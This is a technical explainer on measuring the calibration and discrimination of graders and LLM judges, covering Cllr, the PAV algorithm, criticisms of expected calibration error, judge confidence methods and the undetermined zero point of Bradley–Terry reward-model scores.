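A poor Cllr can result from a poor ranking or a bad scale. To separate the two, we use the *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm* (PAV), which dates from 1955, to find the lowest Cllr the grader could have with the same ranking.

In an example with eight answers, four of them correct, the algorithm first sorts the answers from the lowest grader score to the highest. It gives each answer a starting probability of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. These probabilities match the labels perfectly but do not follow the grader's ranking, because some high-scoring answers have a 0 and some low-scoring ones have a 1. Wherever a probability is higher than the next one, the algorithm pools the two neighbors and sets the probability of every answer in the pool to the pool's share of correct answers. It repeats this until the probabilities never fall as the scores rise.

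| Score | Answer | Starting value | Final probability | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | wrong | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| −1.5 | correct | 1 | 1/3 | −0.69 |
| −1.0 | wrong | 0 | 1/3 | −0.69 |
| −0.5 | wrong | 0 | 1/3 | −0.69 |
| 0.5 | correct | 1 | 2/3 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | correct | 1 | 2/3 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | wrong | 0 | 2/3 | 0.69 |
| 3.0 | correct | 1 | 1 | +∞ |

The answers at −1.5 and −1.0 have the values 1 and 0, so the algorithm pools them at 1/2. The next answer, at −0.5, has a 0, which is lower than 1/2, so it joins the pool and the pool's value drops to 1/3. Further up, the answers at 1.0 and 2.0 also form a pool at 1/2. The answer at 0.5 has a 1, which is higher than 1/2, so it joins them and the pool's value rises to 2/3, leaving no violations.

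We turn the probabilities into log-likelihood ratios by taking their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the share of correct answers in the test set. Here the share is one half, so we subtract zero.

Pooling works because, under any proper scoring rule, the best single value for a group is its share of targets, and the penalty never falls as the value moves further from that share. If the lower-scoring of two neighboring groups has the larger share of targets, moving each group's value toward its own share never raises the penalty, but the required order stops the values once they are equal. The best common value is the share of targets in the combined group. Brümmer and du Preez prove that the final probabilities are optimal for every rule in the family above, including rules with a single threshold, which earlier proofs did not cover. They also prove that the log-likelihood ratios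 are optimal for any prior. *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (2024) notes that the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of scores.

*Minimum Cllr* is the Cllr of these pooled values, and it measures discrimination. The *calibration loss* is the Cllr of the original scores minus this minimum. If we treat the eight original scores as log-likelihood ratios, their Cllr is 0.99, hardly better than having no grader. The pooled values have a Cllr of 0.69, so the calibration loss is 0.30.

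The split is consistent with NIST's actual and minimum costs. Brümmer and de Villiers point out that, at every operating point, the actual cost of the pooled scores equals the minimum cost of the original ones. Minimum Cllr is therefore the average of the minimum costs, just as Cllr is the average of the actual costs. Like the minimum costs, it treats a mismatch between kinds of cases, with scores running high on one and low on another, as poor discrimination.

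Eight answers are far too few for a real test. In the table, PAV gave the top answer an infinite log-likelihood ratio based on one correct label. According to *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013), PAV is optimal only on the data used to fit it. In small test sets, minimum Cllr is therefore too low and the calibration loss too high.

### When a good ranking is worse than no grader

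Suppose a grader gives only two scores, +s and −s. It gives +s to 90% of targets and −s to the other 10%, and for non-targets the shares are reversed. Its Cllr is

0.9 × log₂(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.1 × log₂(1 + e^s)

Changing s has no effect on which items get the higher score. With a threshold of zero the accuracy is always 90%.

| s | Probability implied by +s at even odds | Cllr | Minimum Cllr | Calibration loss |
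|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.60 | 0.469 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.469 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.87 | 0.469 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.15 | 0.469 | 0.69 |

A score of +s is nine times as likely for a target as for a non-target, so the right value of s is ln 9, or about 2.2. The grader with s = 2 is close. At s = 8, the scores imply that the grader is wrong about once in 3,000 cases at even odds, but it is wrong once in ten. Cllr rises above 1 when s passes about 6.9, so a user with no fixed operating point would do better, on average, to ignore the grader with s = 8.

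Multiplying the last grader's scores by 0.27 makes it almost perfectly calibrated. No rescaling can bring Cllr below 0.469, because that would require a better ranking.

### Reading the error-rate plot

Cllr does not show at which effective priors a grader performs badly, so Brümmer and de Villiers use a *normalized Bayes error-rate plot*. The horizontal axis is the log-odds of the effective prior. Applications with rare targets are on the left, and both kinds of error matter equally at zero. The vertical axis is the normalized cost at the Bayes threshold. A value above 1 means the user would do better without the grader.

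The plot has two main curves, one for the actual cost and one for the minimum, and the gap between them shows the effect of miscalibration. For the two-score grader, the curves would pass through these values:

| Effective prior | Minimum | Actual, s = 2 | Actual, s = 6 | Actual, s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
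| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

At an effective prior of 0.5 or 0.2, the overconfidence is harmless. At 0.01, the Bayes threshold is 4.6. A score of 2 is below that, so the user of the well-calibrated grader rejects everything, which is the right decision with evidence this weak. Scores of 6 and 8 are above it, so users of those graders still accept some items, and the false alarms make the result ten times as bad as having no grader. At 0.001, the threshold rises to 6.9, so only the user of the grader with s = 8 still accepts anything.

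Counting errors on a balanced test set would show no difference between these graders. The difference would appear only on traffic with few targets.

Brümmer and de Villiers also put a marker at each end of the plot, beyond which the minimum curve depends on fewer than 30 false alarms or fewer than 30 misses. In their simulation, a deliberately distorted detector appeared to do better than one with the true log-likelihood ratios, but only beyond the left marker, where there were too few false alarms for a reliable comparison. For real systems, they also draw the actual curve for the recordings used to fit the calibration. If that curve is low and the curve for new recordings is high, the calibration did not generalize to the new recordings.

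The area under this plot does not equal Cllr, because dividing by the error rate of a user who ignores the scores magnifies the extremes, which contribute very little to Cllr.

### The case against expected calibration error

Most machine-learning papers measure calibration by the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the items into bins by stated probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, then takes the absolute difference between each bin's average stated probability and its share of targets. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of items in each bin. A common variant bins items by the grader's confidence in its verdict and compares that confidence with the share of verdicts that are right.

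(In forensic science, the letters ECE usually stand for *empirical cross-entropy*, which is a form of the log loss. At even prior odds it equals Cllr. It measures discrimination and calibration together, so a forensic ECE and a machine-learning ECE are not comparable.)

Ferrer and Ramos argue against using ECE, or any other metric that measures only calibration, to choose between systems. Their main reason is that a useless grader gets a perfect calibration score if it gives every answer the base rate, which is the share of answers that are correct.

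Researchers usually deal with this by reporting accuracy alongside ECE. But when one grader has better accuracy and the other has better ECE, these two numbers aren't enough to choose between them. A proper scoring rule measures both kinds of failure in the same units, so researchers can compare the graders on a single score.

Ferrer and Ramos found such a conflict between two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. ResNet-20 had an ECE of 0.8% after calibration, while RepVGG-A2, a larger network, had an ECE of 3.2% without calibration. Someone choosing by ECE would take ResNet-20. But RepVGG-A2 had the lower log loss (0.092 against 0.101, on a scale where always predicting the base rates scores 1) and lower costs in all three decision problems they tried.

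They also consider ECE a poor measure of calibration. In one test, they ran a speaker-verification system on Australian recordings in which only 2% of the trials were targets. The system's ECE was 8.6%, a very large average gap for such a low base rate, but the ECE alone doesn't show that. Its normalized log loss was 1.97, about twice the loss from always predicting the base rate, and calibration reduced it to 0.008. The system separated the voices almost perfectly, and nearly all of its loss came from the scale of its scores.

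ECE can also be too high. Ferrer and Ramos generated 400 items with perfectly calibrated probabilities, and ECE still indicated slight miscalibration, because chance alone makes the share of targets in a bin differ from the average probability. The same is likely when developers check an LLM judge against a few hundred human labels.

The two-score grader shows another weakness of ECE. With equal numbers of targets and non-targets, its ECE is 0.17 at s = 1, 0.098 at s = 6 and 0.100 at s = 8. ECE therefore ranks the cautious grader (s = 1) worst and barely separates the other two, although the grader with s = 6 has a Cllr of 0.87 and the one with s = 8 is worse than no grader. The difference between 99.75% and 99.97% is only a fifth of a percentage point in ECE, but the odds differ by a factor of about seven. The Brier score also ranks the grader with s = 8 (0.100) ahead of the one with s =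 1 (0.119). Whether that order is right depends on whether the users have extreme thresholds.

### Calibration loss as a diagnostic

Ferrer and Ramos recommend measuring calibration loss during development, when someone can still repair the system. They define this loss more broadly than the split of Cllr above. To compute it, the developer fits a calibration map, applies it to the scores, and measures how much a proper scoring rule improves. Ferrer and Ramos prefer to fit the map on separate data or by cross-validation, so that it cannot fit chance patterns in the test labels as PAV can.

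The result is the improvement the developer would get by adding that map to the system. In one example, Ferrer and Ramos used GPT-2, an early language model, to classify short texts as positive or negative. In one setup its error rate was 49.8%, about the same as a coin toss, and its log loss was slightly worse than that of a constant answer. About 62% of the log loss was calibration loss. After Ferrer and Ramos fitted a simple map with a scale and an offset, the error rate fell to 11.3%. The model had ranked the texts quite well, but its probabilities leaned so heavily toward one answer that its decisions were useless, and a developer who looked only at accuracy might have discarded it.

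The measured calibration loss depends on the map used to recalibrate the scores. In another simulation by Ferrer and Ramos, a map that could stretch the scores but not shift them missed most of the miscalibration caused by a wrong prior. A small calibration loss can therefore mean either that the scores are well calibrated or that the developer tried an unsuitable map. PAV, by contrast, is so flexible that it can find miscalibration that isn't there. The two approaches gave similar results on most of the two-class tasks. The largest gaps were in two image tasks with only about 100 targets each, where Ferrer and Ramos could not tell which method was at fault.

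### When calibration is worth reporting alone

Ferrer and Ramos go further and write that reporting a system's calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. This claim seems too strong, because some users need a property that a proper scoring rule does not measure.

One such use is counting. Suppose that a company adds up a grader's probabilities to estimate how many of 10,000 messages are harmful, and that the true number is 100. Grader A gives every message a probability of 0.01. Grader B gives 80 of the harmful messages 0.95 and everything else 0.03. Grader B is far better by any proper scoring rule in common use, with a Brier score of 0.003 against 0.010 and a log loss of 0.038 against 0.056. But its probabilities add up to about 374, while grader A's add up to exactly 100. The accuracy of the count depends only on how close the average probability is to the true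 share of harmful messages, so grader A gives the right answer even though it can't tell harmful messages from harmless ones. Anyone with labelled messages could repair grader B, but readers who have only the company's published total would have no way to correct it.

Calibration also protects a user against harm at an unexpected operating point. The overconfident two-score grader with s = 6 has a Cllr of 0.87. A weaker grader that is right only 70% of the time but is perfectly calibrated has a Cllr of 0.88, so a user choosing by Cllr would narrowly prefer the overconfident one. At an effective prior of 0.01, however, the overconfident grader is ten times as bad as no grader, while the calibrated one does no harm because its scores never reach the threshold. Using scores that are perfectly calibrated for the cases at hand is never worse, on average, than ignoring them. A lower Cllr does not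 guarantee this, because Cllr is an average over operating points.

Ferrer and Ramos would probably reply that a buyer who knows the operating point should compare costs at that point, and they would be right. The argument for calibration applies when a publisher doesn't know its users' priors or costs and can't count on them to recalibrate the grader. Even then, the publisher should report the calibration loss together with Cllr, because a grader that always outputs zero would protect users from miscalibration equally well.

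## How well LLM judges know when they are right

We can test a judge's confidence the way we test any detector's scores. Each verdict is a trial, a correct verdict is a target, and the judge's accuracy is the prior probability of a target. A judge that is right 65% of the time can still be useful if its wrong verdicts tend to have low confidence, because users can act on the confident verdicts and check the rest.

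Developers mainly estimate a judge's confidence from the probability it assigns to its output label, a confidence score it writes, how often its repeated runs agree, or its internal activations.

### Label probabilities and written figures

The model already computes the token probability of its chosen label, so reading it takes no extra computation. This probability is most informative when the judge gives its label straight after reading the responses, but many judges now write out their reasoning first. If the reasoning ends with "the second answer makes an error in step 3, so A is better", almost any language model will give the label A a probability close to 1, even if the error is not real. A high probability then shows that the label follows from the reasoning, but is little evidence that the reasoning is right. The probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, where log loss penalizes mistakes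 most.

Any model that writes text can state its confidence in a few extra words. Radharapu and colleagues asked their judges to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each verdict was to be correct. The ratings were usually too high. One judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was right on 95% of pairs of mathematics answers and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. On pairs of programming answers, it was right only 53% of the time and had an ECE of 0.36, which suggests its average confidence was about 90%. The judge looked well calibrated on mathematics because its accuracy there happened to match its usual confidence.

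The numbers that judges write out are also coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 could give any rating from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Two thirds of the comparisons between similar responses ended in a tie, which gives no preference and therefore no measure of confidence in one.

### Agreement over repeated runs

A developer can also run the judge several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measure its confidence by the share of runs that reach the same verdict. This partly solves the problem that a reasoning judge's token probability depends on a single chain of reasoning, because the agreement rate averages over several.

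Estimating a judge's confidence from the share of ten runs that agree costs about ten times as much as a single run, and the estimate is still noisy. If the judge would reach a verdict in 80% of runs, all ten runs will agree on it about 11% of the time, and the estimated confidence will then be 100%.

A more basic weakness of agreement is that a judge with a fixed bias repeats its mistakes, so its runs can agree on a wrong answer. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 runs and settled on ten, because further runs brought little improvement and tended to make the judges overconfident. J1-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned for judging, matched human preferences about 60% of the time. Its ECE was 0.31, so its runs must have agreed about 90% of the time. J1-Qwen-32B was underconfident on an easy benchmark, where it was right on about 94% of pairs but its runs agreed much less often.

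Repeated runs are more useful for improving the verdict itself. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had judges rate four responses, one of which was the right choice, to each of 1,753 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Averaging eight ratings from GPT-5.4 instead of using one raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at about five times the cost. They counted ties as errors, and ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, so much of the gain probably came from the finer scale that averaging produces.

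The spread of the ratings predicted errors only weakly (AUROC 0.60). The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures discrimination, not calibration.

### The linear-probe study

Radharapu and colleagues looked for a better source of confidence inside the judge. As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, to the next. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a fitted weight and adds up the results. Radharapu and colleagues applied a probe to the hidden state at the last token, from a layer chosen on validation data and usually near the middle of the network. They fitted the weights to predict whether the verdict was right, minimizing the Brier score,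 and clipped the sum to between 0 and 1. Their prompts also told the judge to express any doubts in its reasoning, so the probe could detect hedged wording.

The study covered eight judges. Three were general models (Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B), and three were the J1 models, which are versions of those three fine-tuned for judging. The other two, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama Scout, were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Each judge had its own probe, trained on 4,000 labelled pairs from the PPE dataset. Half of the pairs had human preferences as labels, and half consisted of a correct and an incorrect answer. The tests used other PPE pairs and two benchmarks not used to train the probes: JudgeBench, with 620 difficult pairs, and RewardBench, with about 3,000 mostly easy ones.

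Besides ECE, the study used the *Kuiper statistic*, which needs no bins. An evaluator sorts the verdicts by confidence and keeps a running total, adding one minus the confidence for each right verdict and subtracting the confidence for each wrong one. This study also multiplies each step by the confidence, so that confident verdicts count more. The statistic is the distance between the highest and lowest points of the running total, divided by the number of verdicts. If a judge always gives 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, the total falls by an average of (0.9 − 0.7) × 0.9 per verdict, so the Kuiper statistic is about 0.18.

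The probe had the lowest Kuiper statistic for all eight judges, both on the PPE pairs with a correct answer and on JudgeBench. For Llama 70B on PPE, the probe's statistic was 0.017, against 0.135 for stated confidence and 0.215 for agreement over ten runs. On human preferences, agreement was slightly better than the probe for the two Qwen judges. The probe and stated confidence each need only one run, about a tenth of the computation of the ten-run method.

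Like ECE, the Kuiper statistic measures only calibration. The table gives the study's AUROC figures on JudgeBench for seven of the judges, which show how much the probe provides beyond calibration.

| Judge | Accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 55% | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.524 | 0.188 | 0.119 |
| J1-Llama-8B | 55% | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.263 | 0.135 |
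| Llama 70B | 64% | 0.515 | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 67% | 0.596 | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.155 | 0.074 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 78% | 0.643 | 0.689 | 0.691 | 0.113 | 0.048 |
| Qwen 32B | 80% | 0.515 | 0.692 | 0.712 | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 0.435 | 0.645 | 0.620 | 0.127 | 0.126 |

The probe cut ECE by nearly half or more for five of the seven judges, but it was hardly better than stated confidence at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. With 620 pairs, each AUROC varies by about 0.02 by chance, and most of the differences between the probe and stated confidence are smaller than that. For GPT-OSS-20B, stated confidence had the higher AUROC.

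The probe therefore seems to work mainly as a calibration map. The comparison also favored the probe, because it was trained on 4,000 labels while the stated confidences were left unadjusted. A developer with the same labels could fit a calibration map to the stated confidences, and the AUROC figures suggest this would close most of the gap. This approach would also work for judges whose hidden states are unavailable, including most commercial models.

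Radharapu and colleagues also trained probes with the log loss, and these did much worse on PPE. For Llama 70B on the pairs with a correct answer, the ECE was 0.150 with the log loss and 0.037 with the Brier score. The log loss itself may not be the cause, because a probe trained with it normally outputs log-odds, which need converting to probabilities, and the paper mentions clipping but no such conversion.

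### Too cautious on easy cases

The result was reversed on RewardBench, where stated confidence had a lower Kuiper statistic than the probe for seven of the eight judges. The exception was Llama Scout, the only judge for which the benchmark was not easy, as it was right on only 62% of the pairs. For J1-Llama-8B, ECE was 0.007 with stated confidence and 0.190 with the probe.

Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and suggest that this may be an advantage where false positives are especially harmful. A change in the judge's accuracy between datasets explains the probes' low confidence at least as well. J1-Llama-8B was right on roughly 60% of the PPE pairs used to train its probe but on 84% of the RewardBench pairs. If the probe underestimated accuracy at every confidence level, its ECE implies an average confidence of about 0.65 on RewardBench, close to the accuracy it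 had learned from PPE.

Bayes' rule can correct for the change in the judge's accuracy. The odds of a right verdict rose from 0.60/0.40 to 0.84/0.16, a factor of 3.5. Multiplying the odds for a confidence of 0.65 by 3.5 gives a probability of about 0.87, close to the true accuracy. This assumes that the probe's output has the same distribution on both datasets for right verdicts, and likewise for wrong ones, which will be only roughly true. But the correction needs just one new number, the judge's accuracy on the new cases, which a modest labelled sample can provide.

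The probe's caution also reduces coverage: at a fixed confidence cutoff, fewer verdicts passed with the probe than with stated confidence, though those that passed were more accurate. Since the two methods rank verdicts about equally well, most of the extra accuracy probably comes from passing fewer verdicts. An owner could get a similar effect by raising the cutoff on stated confidence, but only up to a point, because stated confidence takes few distinct values.

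### Why studies disagree about token probability

In the table, stated confidence is at least as good as token probability for every judge, and far better for Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS-20B. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* also reports better calibration for stated confidence, with an average error of 0.12 for probabilities that GPT-5 wrote and 0.27 for token probabilities. But Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), found that token likelihoods separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

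Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination, while the GPT-5 comparison measured calibration. That may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, since the table also shows discrimination. The more important difference is probably which tokens the probability covers. The judges in the probe study wrote long chains of reasoning, and a measure such as perplexity averages over every token they wrote, most of which reflect choices of wording.

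Cacioli's own experiments show how much wording matters. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, making 168,000 trials. Each answer's score was its average log-probability per token. When Cacioli calculated the same score for fixed texts, the models in most conditions gave the correct answer a lower score than their own wrong answer. But correct answers scored 1.7 to 3.4 standard deviations higher than wrong answers picked at random. The models' own mistakes use the wording the models are most likely to produce, which hides the difference in correctness.

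A label such as A or B can be worded only one way, so token probability should work best when the judge gives a label without written reasoning, and worst when it is averaged over long text. This explanation could be tested by running one judge with and without written reasoning and comparing both kinds of confidence.

### Sensitivity and bias

Cacioli's main aim was to apply *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. The theory describes an observer by two numbers. *Sensitivity* measures discrimination as the distance between the scores for signal and noise. The *criterion* is the threshold the observer applies, and it shows any bias toward one answer. Cacioli's observers were models answering questions, so the results may not carry over to judges.

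Cacioli argues that expected calibration error (ECE) cannot show whether a model's sensitivity or its criterion needs fixing. In a comparison of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama had the better ECE (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral had the higher sensitivity (1.97 against 1.39, in standard deviations). Cacioli concludes that Mistral is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones and needs only a different criterion.

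The two-score grader in the previous section showed that the argument is sound, but this example does not support it well. Mistral's AUROC was 0.713 and Llama's was 0.773, the opposite order. The sensitivity figures assume that the scores follow two bell curves, in which case a sensitivity of 1.97 would give an AUROC of about 0.92, so the curves evidently do not fit Mistral's scores. Cacioli warns that Mistral's figure depends heavily on how the scores are binned and considers values of 1.45 to 1.59 more reliable, but even those imply an AUROC of about 0.85.

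In all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, the scores of right answers varied more than those of wrong answers. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the log-likelihood ratio would be a curved function of the score, so a calibration map that only rescales and shifts the scores could not reproduce it exactly.

In Cacioli's experiment, raising the temperature changed both the criterion and sensitivity, although Cacioli had expected it to change only the criterion. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 while accuracy fell, in one model from 59% to 34%. A higher temperature changes the answers themselves, and the scores of right and wrong answers moved further apart. An AUROC for confidence depends on which mistakes a model makes, so a judge with a higher AUROC is not necessarily the better judge, which is why the table above needs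 an accuracy column.

A prompt asking for caution barely moved the criterion, but it made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of questions and lowered their sensitivity. If this also holds for judges, an owner who wants fewer false alarms would do better to change the score threshold than the prompt.

According to a manual check, the automatic scorer used for these results rejected about 30% of correct answers, often because they were wordy or used a name missing from the scorer's list. Cacioli argues that comparisons between conditions still hold because the scorer has trouble with the same questions in each. The ECE figures are less reliable because they depend directly on the measured accuracy.

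### When order changes the probability

A judge's confidence should not depend on which response comes first. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this in *TASTE*, which tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

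Each model gave a probability that one of two proposals was preferred, with the pair presented in both orders. Swapping the order changed these probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

A simple model treats the effect of listing order as a shift in the judge's log-odds. Let q be the evidence for one of two proposals, in log-odds, and let b be the advantage of being listed first. The judge's log-odds for the proposal are q + b when it comes first and q − b when it comes second. With q = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.43, so the verdict depends on the order. Averaging the two log-odds removes b and gives a probability of 0.55, but requires running the judge twice.

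With stronger evidence, the same bias changes the probability much less. If q = 3, the two probabilities are 0.97 and 0.92. A large swing is therefore a sign of weak evidence as well as bias. This fits Baig and colleagues' finding that models with larger swings were less accurate, even though accuracy was averaged over both orders.

### Judges near chance

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but even the best model fairly clearly agreed with the labels less often than other researchers would. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among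 the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

Calibration can do very little for a judge that is right 60% of the time and whose confidence does not separate easy pairs from hard ones. The calibrated probability is 0.6 for every verdict, which gives a Cllr of 0.97, where 1 means no information. A judge that is right 77% of the time would have a Cllr of 0.78. Calibration does prevent harm from overconfidence, since the same judge would have a Cllr of 1.42, worse than no information, if it gave every verdict a confidence of 90%. But an owner who acts only on verdicts with at least 75% confidence would never act on the calibrated judge's verdicts.

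In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested whether calibration changes how judges rank items by applying 17 calibration methods to the ratings of four judges on five datasets. Fourteen of the methods brought the ratings significantly closer to human ones, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. A method that never reverses the order of two scores cannot improve their ranking, and the methods that could reverse the order did not improve it either.

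A map can do more if it takes inputs besides the score. Claude Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Its overall accuracy of 60% implies that it was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points on average. A map with an input for whether the proposals share a question could lower the confidence on such pairs or even reverse the verdicts, but 18 pairs are far too few to fit one.

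More computation can also help, because the judge may find new evidence. Claude Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest, though no other model improved consistently with more effort.

The labels may be part of the problem. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. They had 90 minutes to assess about 15 proposals, or about six minutes each, plus an hour for discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If many of the labels are snap judgments, a model could assess research well and still score poorly, and fitting a map to those labels would train it to predict snap judgments.

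## Why reward-model scores are not probabilities

A reward model outputs only a score, such as 3.2, whereas an LLM judge can also output a probability that its verdict is right. The usual training method for reward models does not fully determine the score.

### The missing zero point

Developers usually train a reward model on people's preferences between two answers to the same prompt, using the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for predicting the winner of a comparison. If r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of answers A and B to prompt x, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

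P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The loss for each pair is the log loss, −ln of the probability given to the preferred answer.

Now add a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt if we like. The difference between two answers to the same prompt becomes

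(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) notes that the ranking of answers within each prompt and the accuracy on pairs don't change either. Benchmarks that compare answers to one prompt therefore can't detect the constant.

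The table shows two invented reward models that differ only in the constant for the first prompt, which is 5 lower in model 2.

| Prompt | Answer | Score, model 1 | Score, model 2 | Win probability of the preferred answer, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | preferred | 4 | −1 | 73% |
| First | rejected | 3 | −2 | |
| Second | preferred | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| Second | rejected | −1 | −1 | |

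In model 1, the rejected answer to the first prompt scores 3 and the preferred answer to the second prompt scores 1. In model 2, they score −2 and 1. Both models fit the training data equally well, so the data cannot determine which of these two answers should score higher.

Training determines the scale of the scores, because doubling every score would change the win probabilities to 88% and 98%, but it does not determine the zero point. The missing zero point doesn't affect best-of-N selection or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compare answers to the same prompt. It matters when a developer applies one threshold to answers from many prompts, for example to filter training data.

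A reward model can be calibrated in two ways. Under *pairwise calibration*, the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer. For example, they prefer it in 73% of pairs whose scores differ by 1. Under *absolute calibration*, a single score corresponds to a known chance that the answer is correct or acceptable. Bradley–Terry training minimizes log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, so it pushes a model toward pairwise calibration but not toward absolute calibration.

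### Score differences as win probabilities

The evidence on pairwise calibration is fairly favorable. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for adding uncertainty estimates to reward models. Two of its base models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, had expected calibration errors (ECE) below 0.1 on RewardBench after training on about 62,000 pairs from another dataset. The smaller models' predictions clustered near 50% and were slightly overconfident farther from it. These results may make reward models look better calibrated than they generally are, because the study had first discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data.

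Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers and one is correct. They converted scores to probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers. Under this model, the probability that an answer is the best is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all four. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the relationship was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the latter two because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

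Some of this link is arithmetic, because if two overconfident models are equally confident, the less accurate one has the larger calibration error. As usual with ECE, a model that gave every answer 25% would also get a perfect score, even though its probabilities wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The published formula divides each score by the sum of the scores and leaves out the exponential. Used literally, it could produce negative "probabilities", and its results would depend on the arbitrary constant. The formula is probably shorthand, since the paper takes exponentials of model outputs elsewhere.

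Even a well-calibrated score difference does not measure how much better one answer is. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest at a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether A is slightly or vastly better. A trivial improvement that everyone notices should therefore produce a larger difference than a major one that divides annotators. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a group of reward functions so that the share favoring an answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. On a benchmark that records only the majority's choice, such a group would look underconfident, although it describes the annotators correctly.

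### What the undetermined part contains

The Bradley–Terry loss permits any constant for each prompt, but training need not produce random ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. For each of six reward models, they pooled four answers to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% that the model scored highest. The kept answers had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice and 3.73 for the best possible one. The three models trained on pairs did only slightly worse than the three trained on ratings.

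Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed the constant by scoring twelve separately generated answers for each prompt and subtracting their average from the scores of the four candidates. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It fell most for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a pair-trained model, which lost about three quarters of its advantage over random choice. Much of the usefulness of its scores across prompts therefore came from the constant, which its training loss ignores. This is likely because one network scores every prompt, so the features that lower a vague answer's score on one prompt also lower the scores of vague answers on others.

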